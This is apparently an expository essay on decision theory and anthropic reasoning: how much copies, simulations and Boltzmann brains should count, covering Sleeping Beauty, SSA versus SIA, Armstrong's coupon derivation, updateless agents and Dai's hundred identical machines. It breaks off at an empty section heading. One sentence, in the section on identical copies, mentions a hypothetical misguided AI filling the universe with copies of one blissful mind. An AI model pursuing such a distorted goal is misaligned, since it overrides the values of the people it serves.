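# How much copies, simulations and Boltzmann brains should count in an agent's decisions

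## What does it mean to give a copy, a simulation or a Boltzmann brain a weight?

Many ethical theories, and most formal models of decision-making, judge an action by adding up how well or badly things go for everyone it affects. The sum is easy to set up as long as every person has one brain and one history. It would be harder to set up if computers could run the same mind several times, or if complete brains occasionally formed by chance out of diffuse matter and then fell apart, as some theories in cosmology imply. Anyone adding up value in such a world has to decide how much each occurrence of a mind counts.

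An *instance* is one physical occurrence of a mind, or of a given stretch of its experience. An *instance weight* is the factor by which an agent multiplies the value of what happens to one instance. An agent that gives every instance a weight of 1 treats a second run of the same mind exactly as it would treat a second person. An agent that gives an instance a weight of 0 ignores it. Fractional weights are also mathematically possible.

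### Four kinds of instance

A *lockstep copy* runs the same program on the same inputs as another instance, so the two never diverge. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes two deterministic computers that start the same program from the same initial state. The program contains both a mind and its virtual world. Because nothing enters from outside, the machines pass through the same sequence of states. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, imagines a hundred such machines scattered across the universe, all running the same simulation of humanity and none physically influencing another. Ordinary twins are not lockstep copies, and neither is a duplicate who wakes up in a different room from the original, because they receive different inputs and their minds soon diverge.

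A *redundant computation* is one that hardware carries out more than once, or with more matter than it needs. If an engineer doubles every logic gate in a computer that runs one mind, and merges the outputs of each pair before they feed the next pair, the machine still runs one program. If the engineer instead insulates the two sets of gates from each other throughout, the result is two separate computers, and therefore two copies of the mind running in lockstep.

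A *simulated person* is an instance inside a computer simulation, and a *base-level instance* is one that is not. *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) gives an example in which someone scans you while you sleep and reproduces you in a computer. *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) considers a vastly larger case, in which advanced civilisations might run "ancestor-simulations" of their own evolutionary history, including the people in it. Both examples assume that a suitable program on a powerful enough computer would have experiences. For someone who rejects this assumption, nothing good or bad ever happens to a simulated person, so the question of weight does not arise.

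A *Boltzmann brain* is an observer that arises from a random thermal or quantum fluctuation and usually lasts a very short time. Over an enormous stretch of time, particles might drift together into a brain that seems to remember a breakfast that never happened, then disperse a moment later. Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, contrasts such brains with ordinary observers, who evolve in the long aftermath of a Big Bang. In some cosmological models, Boltzmann brains vastly outnumber ordinary observers, so their weight could matter.

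The categories overlap. The simulated people on Dai's hundred machines are also lockstep copies, and a Boltzmann brain can match an ordinary brain exactly for as long as it lasts.

### The weight as one factor in a sum

Suppose that an agent is choosing a policy, meaning a rule that fixes what it will do in each situation it might face. It does not know which possible world is the actual one. The value of the policy is then

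V = Σ P(w) × Σ m(i) × v(i)

The outer sum runs over possible worlds w, and the inner sum runs over the instances i that exist in w if the agent follows the policy. P(w) is the probability of the world, m(i) is the instance weight, and v(i) is the value to that instance of what happens to it. The notation is only for exposition, and the papers discussed here mostly use other terms. P(w) is what Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls a non-anthropic probability, the probability an outsider would give to the world without using the fact of existing in it. Disputes over how much copies, simulations and Boltzmann brains count are disputes about m(i).

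Dai's story shows how much that factor can affect a decision. The organisation that maintains the hundred machines is running out of money. It can shut down ninety-nine of them and keep one for certain, or it can stake its remaining money on a fair gamble, with a 1 in 100 chance of saving all hundred and otherwise losing them all. Suppose each machine's run is a single instance, and survival is worth 1 to it. If every instance has a weight of 1, the safe option is worth 1, and the gamble is worth 1/100 × 100, which is also 1. If the copies instead share one unit of weight, so that each of n running copies has a weight of 1/n, the safe option is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth only 1/100. The probabilities and the facts about what life is like on a machine are the same in both calculations, which differ only in m(i).

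### Location, quantity and worth

People who seem to disagree about copies are often answering different questions.

Some people who give an instance a weight are asking which instance they are. A person can know everything about how the world is laid out and still not know her own place in it. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, distinguishes uncertainty about what the world is like from uncertainty about one's own spatial or temporal location in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* quotes a standard example from the philosopher John Perry, who followed a trail of spilled sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was making the mess himself. A scanned person going to sleep faces a stranger question, whether she will wake up in her bed or in the simulation. Physics describes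 one body in the evening and several instances in the morning, and McQueen and Müller point out that current physical theory gives no further information about which of them "I" will be. A probability assigned to an answer to such a question is called a *self-locating probability*.

The amount of experience is a separate question, which someone could settle without knowing which instance she is. Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or only one, and he sets aside whether they belong to one person or two. He also separates the quantity of experience from its quality. Even if a second brain in pain doubles the amount of pain in the world, neither brain feels worse than it would alone.

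A weight can also stand for how much an experience is worth, as distinct from how much experience there is. A commenter under Dai's post raised this distinction by asking why people prefer to keep one machine for certain. They might believe that identical copies share a single stream of experience, or they might accept that there are many streams but hold that two identical ones are not twice as valuable as one. The same distinction arises within a single life. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the duration of a pleasant or painful experience should be measured by clock time or by how long it seems to the subject.

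Suppose two lockstep copies are each in a pain that would count as −10 on its own. Someone who believes there are two experiences of equal worth gets a total of −20. Someone who believes there is only one experience gets −10, and so does someone who accepts that there are two but thinks the repetition adds nothing. The last two people would act alike, and the formula could record either view by giving each copy a weight of 1/2. But an argument about how brains produce experience might change the mind of the person who believes there is only one experience, and it should not change the other's.

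### Sleeping Beauty and two rules for self-location

The standard test case for self-locating probability is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga's paper made famous. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that erases her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell what day it is. How confident should she then be that the coin landed heads?

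One answer is 1/2. She was certain beforehand that the coin was fair and that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new information about it. The other answer is 1/3, since over many repetitions of the experiment about a third of all wakings would follow heads. Elga defends 1/3 by a route that does not need the repetitions. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday, so those two wakings deserve equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the researchers could just as well wait until after the Monday waking to toss the coin, and a fair coin that is still to be tossed has even chances. Monday-with-heads therefore deserves the same credence as Monday-with-tails. All three possibilities are then equal, and each gets 1/3. (Which bets she should accept depends on more than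 this number.)

Armstrong also discusses a variant called the incubator, in which there is no sleeper before the coin toss. The toss determines whether one person comes into existence or two identical people do, in separate identical rooms. The arithmetic is the same, with copies in place of wakings.

The *self-sampling assumption*, or SSA, generalises the answer 1/2. An observer keeps the non-anthropic probability of each world, then reasons as if she were a random draw from the actual observers in that world who belong to her *reference class*. This class is the set of observers among whom she might count herself. If it holds only Beauty's own wakings, heads gets 1/2 and each of the two tails wakings gets 1/4. On learning that it is Monday, she must raise heads to 2/3, which is odd because the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. The choice of class also affects the result. If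 the class also includes eight bystanders, Beauty's situation belongs to one observer in nine under heads and two in ten under tails, so her credence in heads falls to 5/14, or about 0.36. As more bystanders are added, it approaches 1/3.

The *self-indication assumption*, or SIA, tells an observer to reason as if she were randomly drawn from all possible observers, each weighted by the probability of the world that contains it. Beauty's three possible wakings are each in a world with a probability of 1/2, so each gets a probability of 1/3. The reference class no longer matters, provided that it includes every situation she could be in. (Older texts can be confusing because Bostrom called this rule "SIA+SSA"; Armstrong's shorter usage is the common one.) SIA favours worlds with more observers, without limit. If tails created a million identical people and heads only one, a newly created person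 who followed SIA would think tails a million times as likely as heads. Under SSA, with only the created people in the reference class, she would still think heads and tails equally likely.

### Adding up and averaging

Total and average utilitarianism are theories of value, whereas SSA and SIA are rules about belief. The total view ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, so it sets m(i) at 1 for every individual. The average view divides that sum by the number of individuals, so it sets m(i) at 1/N in a world of N individuals. If Beauty enjoys a breakfast worth 3 each time she wakes, and each waking counts as an individual, then heads is worth 3 on either view, while tails is worth 6 on the total view and 3 on the average view. Averaging makes each individual's weight depend on how many others exist, however far away they are, so it matters whether the agent averages over the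 whole population or only over its own copies. Neither theory defines an individual, so a total utilitarian who regards two lockstep copies as one individual will count them once.

### Choosing without updating

An *updateless agent* picks the policy that does best across all possible worlds, weighted by their prior probabilities. It sticks to that policy and does not revise those probabilities when it learns who or where it is. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory, and Armstrong describes his anthropic decision theory as a version of it for problems of self-location.

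*SUDT* (Benja, 2014), a simplified account of the theory, gives an example that doesn't involve copies. An experimenter puts a million people in separate rooms. They all want the same outcome and reason in the same way. The experimenter tosses a biased coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, everyone has to name a side of the coin. If it lands tails, only one person, whom the experimenter picks at random, has to name a side. The group wins if the answers match the coin.

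The experimenter comes to your room and asks you the question. If the coin landed tails, there was only one chance in a million that you would be the person to answer, so the odds are now about 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads. Someone who acts on those odds says "heads" and expects the others to do the same, but a group that follows this policy wins only one game in a thousand. The updateless agent says "tails", and its group wins 999 games in a thousand. One commenter, discussing a variant with copies, replied that an updating agent could reach the same answer as the updateless agent if she took responsibility for only a fraction of the joint decision.

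When the people in the rooms are copies of one agent, the updateless procedure stays the same. P(w) keeps its prior value, and the agent never needs a probability of being any particular instance. The decision theory also does not supply a value for m(i). One reader asked Benja about an agent that cares nothing for worlds it does not inhabit. Benja answered that an agent's values are part of the definition of the problem, and that the decision theory is not meant to constrain them.

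## Why does the weighting become a value once self-locating probabilities are dropped?

Under SIA, Sleeping Beauty has a credence of 2/3 in tails when she wakes. An updateless Beauty has no such credence, but she still wakes twice if the coin lands tails, and she may care what she gains or loses at the second waking. How much she cares then affects her decisions in the way the credence would have. Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a coupon in his anthropic decision theory.

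At each waking, the researchers offer Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and nothing if it landed heads. What is the highest price, £x, that she should pay?

### Why a credence does not fix the price

Suppose Beauty follows SIA. One coupon then seems worth £2/3 to her. But if the coin landed tails she will make the same choice at both wakings, since she cannot tell them apart, and whether she should count the other purchase depends on her decision theory. A causal decision theorist counts only what her own act brings about, so she considers one coupon. An evidential decision theorist counts everything her act is evidence for, so she considers two. If she cares equally about the money at each waking, the highest acceptable prices are:

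| Rule for belief | She counts one purchase (causal) | She counts both (evidential) |
|---|---|---|
| SSA (tails 1/2) | £1/2 | £2/3 |
| SIA (tails 2/3) | £2/3 | £4/5 |

Armstrong points out that an evidential agent who follows SSA generally makes the same decisions as a causal agent who follows SIA. Here both pay up to £2/3, so someone who saw Beauty buy at 66p and refuse at 67p could not tell which of the two she was. The same pairings appear in game theory. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies games in which a player forgets her earlier moves. It compares two solution concepts with the simpler standard of choosing the strategy that is best before the game starts. One concept joins evidential decision theory to a halfer's beliefs, and the other joins causal decision theory to a thirder's.

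Armstrong also doubts that the usual grounds for preferring one probability to another still work in these cases. Long-run frequencies support 1/2 if Beauty counts experiments and 1/3 if she counts wakings, but she can't work out which to count from the idea of frequency alone. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together lose her money whatever happens. To build one against Beauty, a bookmaker also has to assume something about how much she minds a loss at the other waking. Armstrong therefore sets the credences aside and derives the decision directly.

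### The assumptions

The derivation uses the non-anthropic probabilities (1/2 for each side of the coin), Beauty's utility function, the fact that her copies are identical, and ordinary expected-utility reasoning. Armstrong adds three principles, starting with the one he considers most intuitive and ending with the least.

*Anthropic diachronic consistency* allows an agent to commit her future self to a decision, unless that future self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. Beauty can commit herself on Sunday for both wakings, but on Monday she cannot commit herself for Tuesday, because the drug will erase her memory of the commitment. The principle is motivated by a familiar argument in decision theory that an outsider who can predict how someone's preferences will shift can profit at her expense by trading with her before and after the shift.

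Under *irrelevant outside details*, identical agents who face identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike however they came to be there. Armstrong needs this principle for the incubator, where no one exists on Sunday to make a commitment. He imagines giving Beauty an extra potion that removes all her memories from before Monday but leaves her preferences and knowledge intact. If the lost memories have no bearing on the choice, she should choose as she would have with them. Her position now matches that of a newly created person.

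The principle of *irrelevant inside details* is used only for selfish agents. Under this principle, agents should make the same decision in two problems if each joint decision gives them the same utilities with the same probabilities in both, even if the problems differ in who the agents are or how their utilities arise.

### Deriving the prices

On Sunday, Beauty considers a policy of buying a coupon each time she wakes. If the coin lands heads, she buys one worthless coupon and loses x, and if it lands tails, she buys two and gains 1 − x on each.

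If she is a total utilitarian, and counts what she gains at each waking separately, the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2.

This is positive as long as x is below 2/3. If she is an average utilitarian, she divides the gain after tails by the two wakings, so the policy is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she stops buying at 1/2. At a price of 60p the total utilitarian expects to gain 10p and buys, while the average utilitarian expects to lose 10p and refuses. They agree that the coin is fair, and neither has used a probability that today is Tuesday. An agent devoted to some impersonal cause, such as making as many paperclips as possible, pays up to 2/3 as well, because every pound from either waking goes to the cause.

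Copies need not be exactly alike for this reasoning to work. Armstrong gives a variant in which the second copy dislikes trading and loses a further 5p of utility if she buys. At a price of 60p, each copy would refuse if she considered only her own purchase. If both assume that they will choose alike, the first expects a gain of 0.10 and the second a gain of 0.05, so both buy and the assumption comes true. At 66p, the same assumption gives 0.01 for the first and −0.04 for the second, so only the first would buy and the assumption would be false. Armstrong calls an assumption that makes itself true a *self-confirming linking*. In the general form of his theory, an agent accepts such linkings with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using non-anthropic probabilities. He does not claim that every rational agent must follow the general form, since agents who differ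 may also have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

### Selfish agents

Armstrong concluded that "selfish" covers two different sets of preferences. He had at first grouped selfish agents with average utilitarians and given them a price of 1/2. Readers objected that a selfish person should ignore worlds in which she never exists, and that this raises her price to 2/3.

His later version adds a second person, Snow White. If the coin lands tails, the incubator creates both women. If it lands heads, it creates one of them at random. The three possibilities have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A *physically selfish* Beauty cares only about the particular individual she is, so a world with Snow White alone is worth 0 to her. Buying the coupon is then worth

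¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − ¾x,

and she pays up to 2/3. A *psychologically selfish* Beauty cares about whoever has her memories and character. If Snow White has them too, a loss to a lone Snow White is as bad for her as a loss to a lone Beauty. The middle term becomes ¼ × (−x), the total becomes ½ − x, and her top price falls to 1/2. Someone who would calmly step into a machine that scans her, rebuilds her elsewhere and destroys the original has preferences of this psychological kind.

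In ordinary life, a person has one body and one stream of memories, so both kinds of selfishness lead to the same choices and her behaviour doesn't reveal which kind she has. Armstrong thinks selfishness is an unstable concept, because an agent who could rewrite her own definition of it would have a motive to do so. He would also start from what an agent wants and derive a useful notion of identity from that, whereas philosophers often try to settle who counts as "me" first and then derive what I should want.

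The physically selfish agent's expected utility is half the total utilitarian's at every price. This factor doesn't change the most that either of them would pay, but it does affect an agent with mixed motives. An agent who gives equal weight to the total and average utilitarian's utilities pays up to 0.60. If the physically selfish utility replaces the total one, she pays only up to about 0.57.

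### One parameter moves the odds

The prices of 1/2 and 2/3 are two points on a continuous scale. Let the first waking after tails have a weight of 1 and the second a weight of w. The value of buying is then

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 + w)(1 − x),

which is zero when

x = (1 + w)/(2 + w).

Beauty will pay at most 1/2 if w is 0, 3/5 if w is 1/2, and 2/3 if w is 1. An agent who cared twice as much about the second waking as about the first would pay up to 3/4. The coin is fair in every case, and only the concern for the second waking changes. Anyone who inferred Beauty's credence in tails from these prices would wrongly conclude that her beliefs had changed.

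The price depends only on the sum of Beauty's two weights. Weights of 1 and 1/2 lead to the same price as weights of 3/4 and 3/4. An average utilitarian, who gives each waking 1/2, therefore pays the same as someone who gives the first waking 1 and the second 0.

The formula also allows negative weights. Armstrong mentions Sleeping Anti-Beauty, whose two copies in the tails world have opposed aims, so that what one gains the other loses. Setting w to −1 gives a price of 0, because her winnings after tails cancel out. He describes psychologically selfish Beauty as an even mixture of the total utilitarian and Anti-Beauty. The average of their weights, 1 and −1, is 0, which brings the price back to 1/2.

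With large populations, the weights can produce very long odds. In Nick Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher, two physical theories fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who follows SIA concludes that the more populous theory is a trillion trillion times likelier, and offers to bet at those odds before anyone runs the experiment. Armstrong supposes that one such philosopher exists in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. A total utilitarian philosopher would accept the long odds, because a trillion trillion copies would win the bet if the larger universe is real. A psychologically selfish one would bet at even odds. Both can agree with the physicists that the theories are equally likely, so neither has a reason to call off the experiment. The total utilitarian's bet seems strange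 because it lets enormous stakes outweigh everything else, which many people dislike in expected-utility reasoning generally.

Averaging can lead an agent to choose as if she accepted the Doomsday argument, even though she thinks extinction no more likely than anyone else does. The Doomsday argument applies SSA to humanity's birth order. If we are a random draw from all humans who will ever live, our place among the first hundred billion or so is less surprising if there will not be many more. In Armstrong's example, an average utilitarian chooses between two coupons. One pays £1 if a certain event saves humanity, which would greatly increase the number of people who ever live. The other pays £1 if an unrelated event of equal probability happens. Suppose each probability is 1/2 and survival would make the total population ten times larger. The unrelated coupon is then worth 5.5 times as much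 to her, because half of its payouts would come in the smaller population, where an extra pound raises the average more.

### Chocolate and distant planets

Paying coupons in money creates a complication, because Beauty can save her winnings from both wakings in one account. *Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) instead uses chocolate, which she eats and has forgotten by the next waking. At each waking, she chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh at that waking, falls below p. Her probability of heads is supposed to be the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two offers.

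Choosing heads always gives her one chocolate with a probability of 1/2. Choosing the random number gives her one chance of p after heads and two such chances after tails. If a second, identical chocolate is worth as much as the first, the two offers are equal when

½ = ½ × p + ½ × 2p,

so p is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times is no better than eating it once, what matters after tails is the chance of at least one chocolate, which is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². The condition becomes

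½ = ½ × p + ½ × (2p − p²), or p² − 3p + 1 = 0,

and the solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, about 0.382. Matolcsi's own intuition is that two forgotten chocolates are somewhat better than one but less than twice as good, which puts his "probability" of heads somewhere between the two figures. If the second chocolate is worth exactly half as much as the first, for example, it is 3 − √7, or about 0.354.

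Someone who ignores repetition gets 0.382, not the 1/2 that the coupon formula gives when w is 0, because the fresh draw at the second waking is another chance to win her one valuable chocolate. If the researchers used the same random number at both wakings, she would not have that second chance and her answer would be 1/2. For any w, the answer would then be 1/(2 + w), which matches the coupon. So even with w fixed, two bets that both seem to measure her probability of heads can give different numbers.

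Matolcsi then replaces the chocolate with a new happy planet, far away and unaffected by anything on Earth. He thinks that Beauty's implied probability of heads goes back to 1/3. Two winning wakings now create two planets, and if their inhabitants lead different lives, we don't have to decide whether a repeated experience counts again. Beauty still wakes twice, but her wakings matter only for the choices she makes, because the value is now in the planets.

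Using a happy planet as the payoff does not work for every bet. If Beauty bets on whether she is in a simulation, someone has to decide whether the planet appears inside or outside the simulation. If she bets on how many alien civilisations there are, one more happy planet may add less value in a universe that already has many. Matolcsi concludes that no type of bet gives a clean definition of probability for all such questions. When someone asks him about the probability of being in a simulation, he asks which decision depends on it.

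### What behaviour can reveal

The coupon formula extends to any coin. Let q be the probability of tails, let T be the total weight of the wakings at which Beauty buys after tails, and let H be the corresponding weight after heads. Her highest price is

x = qT/(qT + (1 − q)H).

If T and H are equal, they cancel, and the price is q. Almost every bet people make is like this. Rain tomorrow does not change how many copies of someone are deciding whether to take an umbrella, so the odds at which she would bet on rain are a fair guide to her probability of rain. Matolcsi keeps ordinary probabilities for such questions, and Armstrong's derivation depends on assigning 1/2 to each side of the coin. If the coin were biased, with a 9/10 chance of tails, Beauty's highest price would rise to 0.90 when w is 0 and to about 0.95 when w is 1. Some writers go further and treat the probabilities of worlds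 as degrees of caring too, but the coupon argument does not require this.

When T and H differ, the price fixes only the ratio of qT to (1 − q)H. A Beauty who pays up to 2/3 may think the coin is fair and give both wakings full weight, or think it lands tails two times in three and give the second waking no weight. An observer could tell these apart by having her bet on the same coin outside the experiment, where she wakes only once however it lands. A self-locating probability is much harder to separate from a weight, because both affect her choices only when the number of instances varies between worlds, and they enter the sum as factors of the same product.

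Some work on betting still seems to favour one credence. In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) objects to the common assumption that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. Abramowitz finds that, under a strategy that is optimal in the long run, a Beauty who bets as a halfer is open to Dutch books spread over time, while one who bets as a thirder is not. But this Beauty wants to increase her wealth, and a pound adds the same amount to it whichever waking she wins it at, so she has already chosen w = 1. A Beauty who won chocolate that she would later forget, and who did not care about repetition, would have no wealth to protect.

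### Is the equivalence only a calculating device?

In an online discussion of Armstrong's theory, one critic complained that it was a neat calculating trick mistaken for something deeper. An average utilitarian may pay the same price as someone who follows SSA, the critic argued, but that does not make SSA a disguised form of average utilitarianism. The critic thought a theory of anthropic reasoning should stand on its own, with a theory of value used afterwards to rank the outcomes.

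A defender replied that decisions depend on values in the same way when no copies are involved. Suppose an agent guesses the result of a fair coin toss. She gets $100 if she correctly guesses heads, and two strangers get $100 each if she correctly guesses tails. She can't choose from the probabilities alone, because she also has to decide how much the strangers matter to her. Beauty likewise has to decide how much her other waking matters, and anthropic decision theory takes her answer as an input, as any decision theory would.

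The reply successfully defends the derivation, but it does not justify Armstrong's further claim that probability is the wrong tool in these situations. Two people can act alike for different reasons, and one of them may still be mistaken about what day it is. A commenter under Matolcsi's post similarly argued that how likely something is and which bets would win are different ideas, even where they lead to the same number. But Beauty can accept this and still use the coupon formula, because a policy chosen on Sunday does not depend on any opinion she has about whether today is Tuesday.

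### The case for updating anyway

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) defends the agent in the bottom right corner of the table above, who pays up to £4/5. This agent uses her own situation as evidence about which world she is in and, as an evidential decision theorist, also counts everyone whose choice is correlated with hers. Critics say this counts the copies twice.

The best-known objection is a Dutch book due to the philosopher Rachael Briggs. With DiGiovanni's version set in whole dollars, Beauty gets a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. She expects to gain $1.50 and accepts. At each waking she gets another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. With a credence of 2/3 in tails, and two linked wins if tails is right, she calculates

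⅓ × (−19) + ⅔ × 12 ≈ 1.67

and accepts again. If the coin landed heads, she has won 17 and lost 19. If it landed tails, she has lost 14 and won 12. She is $2 poorer either way. An agent who keeps tails at 1/2 and counts both wins values the second bet at −$3.50 and refuses it.

The double counting can occur even when worlds have the same number of people. DiGiovanni cites an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which someone is 50% confident of a mathematical statement and checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. If the calculator gives "true", then intuitively she should bet at 99%. But suppose the universe is large enough to contain many copies of her with the same calculator, and she cares about all their winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true" and bet as she does. If it is false, only 1% do. Updating on the result gives her odds of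 99 to 1, and counting the copies multiplies them by another 99, so she bets as if she were 99.99% sure. If she instead stays at 50% and only counts the copies, she bets at 99%. An updateless agent's actions therefore still depend on evidence about the world, because her policy can have her act differently on different results.

DiGiovanni answers that the sure loss is not a sign of a mistake. If Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet and will commit to taking only the first bet. If she cannot, she no longer has Sunday's point of view when she wakes. She believes tails is likelier, knows her choices are linked, and sees no reason to give heads equal weight. He accepts that someone may hold, as a basic principle, that decisions should be best from the earlier standpoint, and he does not claim to refute that view.

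He also thinks the objection proves too little. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes a case in which the wakings differ in an irrelevant detail. An evidential agent can then lose money for certain even if her only anthropic update is to rule out worlds in which nobody sees what she sees. DiGiovanni adds a case in which ten people stand in separate cubicles while a coin is tossed. After heads, God gives a red jacket to one of them at random, and after tails to all ten. Everyone in a red jacket may take a bet that pays $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. Someone who cares only about her own winnings, and who does not update on her jacket, thinks the bet is worth ½ × 5 − ½ × 1 = $2. But before the toss, a plan to accept it was worth ½ × 1/10 × 5 − ½ × 1 = −$0.25 to each person. An agent who updates on her jacket gives heads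 a probability of 1/11 and correctly refuses.

DiGiovanni also argues that beliefs should not depend on preferences. In the examples where updating leads to a loss, the agent is an evidential decision theorist and cares about her copies. If she became selfish, or came to doubt evidential decision theory, the objection to updating would no longer apply. She would then have to change her belief about how the coin landed because her values had changed, and he can think of no other subject on which people form beliefs that way.

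DiGiovanni also argues directly for updating. To find how strongly "I observe this" supports a world, he multiplies the chance that I would exist in that world by the chance that, if I did, I would be one of the observers who see this. If I am equally likely to be any observer, the second factor is the share of observers who see it. Suppose a small world has 10 observers, 2 of whom see what I see, and a large world has 100, of whom 5 do. The shares are 1/5 and 1/20. If I was certain to exist in either world, the evidence favours the small one by 4 to 1, as it does under SSA with every observer in the reference class. If my chance of existing was proportional to the number of observers, the evidence favours the large one by 5 to 2, as it does under SIA. He finds the SSA version somewhat more compelling. Both versions assume that "I" could have been any of the observers, and he grants that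 someone may reasonably reject this and hold that each person could only have been the person she is.

An updateless agent can accept most of this. She gets the red-jacket case right without updating, because she evaluates the plan before the toss and finds it is worth −$0.25. DiGiovanni himself says that if an agent chooses policies this way, the anthropic rule behind her beliefs makes no difference to her actions. His defence is meant for agents who choose afresh at each moment, and even they need something like w. If Beauty follows SIA and evidential decision theory but gives the second purchase after tails a weight of w, the most she will pay is 2(1 + w)/(3 + 2w). That price rises from 2/3 when w is 0 to 4/5 when w is 1. Her credence raises the price, but she still has to decide how much a copy's winnings matter.

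In the discussion under the post, a commenter argued that agents able to modify themselves would often have reason to stop updating, so most of the thinking in the universe would come from agents that don't update. The commenter thought it would be odd if updating were correct but almost nobody did it. DiGiovanni replied that those agents don't update because their earlier selves chose to bind them, and that he is not bound by any such choice. He thinks an agent that becomes updateless should keep the probabilities it has at that moment, including whatever it has already inferred from its own existence. The commenter saw no obvious reason to choose those probabilities over earlier ones. A person who adopts today's probabilities could also think that her fifteen-year-old self would have made the same resolution, had she known of the idea, and go back to the probabilities she had then.

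## Does an exact copy count again?

The most Sleeping Beauty will pay for a coupon depends on how much weight she gives to a second waking, and her decision theory does not determine that weight. Wei Dai's story of the hundred machines raises the same question on a larger scale. Every machine runs the same simulation of humanity in lockstep, and the choice is between keeping one machine for certain and a 1 in 100 chance of keeping them all.

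Suppose the first copy has weight 1 and each further copy has weight w. A hundred copies are then worth 1 + 99w, and the gamble is worth 0.01(1 + 99w). Another possible rule values n copies at the square root of n, so a hundred copies are worth 10 and the gamble is worth 0.1. The safe option is worth 1 under every rule.

| Rule | Value of 100 copies | Value of the gamble | Chance of winning that would make the gamble as good as the safe option |
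|---|---|---|---|
| Full count (w = 1) | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Half weight for each extra copy (w = 1/2) | 50.5 | 0.505 | about 2% |
| Square root of the number | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| Counting once (w = 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |

Dai prefers the safe option and guesses that most people would. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* he calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality": extra copies add little value, and losing some of them matters little as long as one survives. He sees the same intuition when people place little value on a universe that a misguided AI has filled with copies of one blissful mind. But preferring the safe option at these odds shows only that extra copies count for less than the first. Someone who refuses a 1% chance of saving every machine, but would just accept a 5% chance, has a w of about 0.19 and is far from ignoring extra copies.

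Some of Dai's readers tried to explain the preference without discounting copies. One cited ordinary risk aversion. People avoid risks with money because their first $100 does more for them than their last. Another reader pointed out that a similar explanation here would require the first simulation to be worth more than the hundredth, which is what Dai was trying to explain. Someone else attributed the preference to self-interest and thought an impartial utilitarian would be indifferent. Yet if the organisation picks the surviving machine at random, any given machine has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving under either option, so an inhabitant who cares only about her own machine has no reason to prefer the safe one. To prefer it, she must also want some copy to survive, which is the same intuition Dai started with.

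One reader changed the story so that somebody else is already running fifty more copies, which are safe whatever happens. Indifference between the two options then seemed more reasonable. A flat discount implies indifference, because keeping one machine adds w and a 1 in 100 chance of keeping a hundred adds 0.01 × 100w = w. Under the square-root rule the safe option is still better, adding about 0.070 compared with 0.052. If extra copies count for nothing, all hundred machines now add no value, and the organisation could switch them off and spend the money on having a good time. The reader rejected switching them off and concluded that indifference between Dai's two options was counterintuitive but not wrong.

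### One experience or two

Dai's preference could come from a belief about how many experiences there are. Suppose two brains are alike down to the last atom, and each would have a certain experience if it existed alone. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two experiences, which feel exactly alike. *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one, with both brains underlying it.

Bostrom defends Duplication with an ethical argument. If Unification is true, copying a brain in severe pain adds no pain to the world, so nobody could object to the copying on grounds of suffering. Torturing a person would also add no pain if their brain ended up in a state that some other brain was already in. Bostrom finds it farfetched that a distant duplicate could excuse torture.

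The argument moves from a moral judgement to a fact about minds, which may seem backwards. Bostrom replies that the dispute gets part of its content from its practical consequences, and that without them it would be little more than a dispute about words. Even so, the argument won't persuade someone who doesn't share the judgement. One of Dai's readers, for example, saw no difference between torturing fifty synchronised copies of a mind and torturing one.

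There is also a case for Unification. The philosopher Arnold Zuboff imagines two identical brains with identical inputs at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts between them, one small piece at a time, until all the matter has changed places. You never seem to cross the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff infers that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom answers that two streams of experience run throughout the operation, one at each end. Whether the brains moved or only exchanged their matter is a puzzle about identity that doesn't affect the number of streams.

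Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, gives a more general reason to take Unification seriously. If a conscious experience depends only on how a system processes information, it is hard to see why the number or location of the systems doing the processing should make a difference. The same reasoning applies to runs of a program at different times. Relativity makes it awkward to hold that simultaneous copies share an experience while successive ones do not. Two copies too far apart for light to pass between them would share one experience, which would have to split in two as soon as one copy moved to where light from the other could reach it.

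### A second experience of less value

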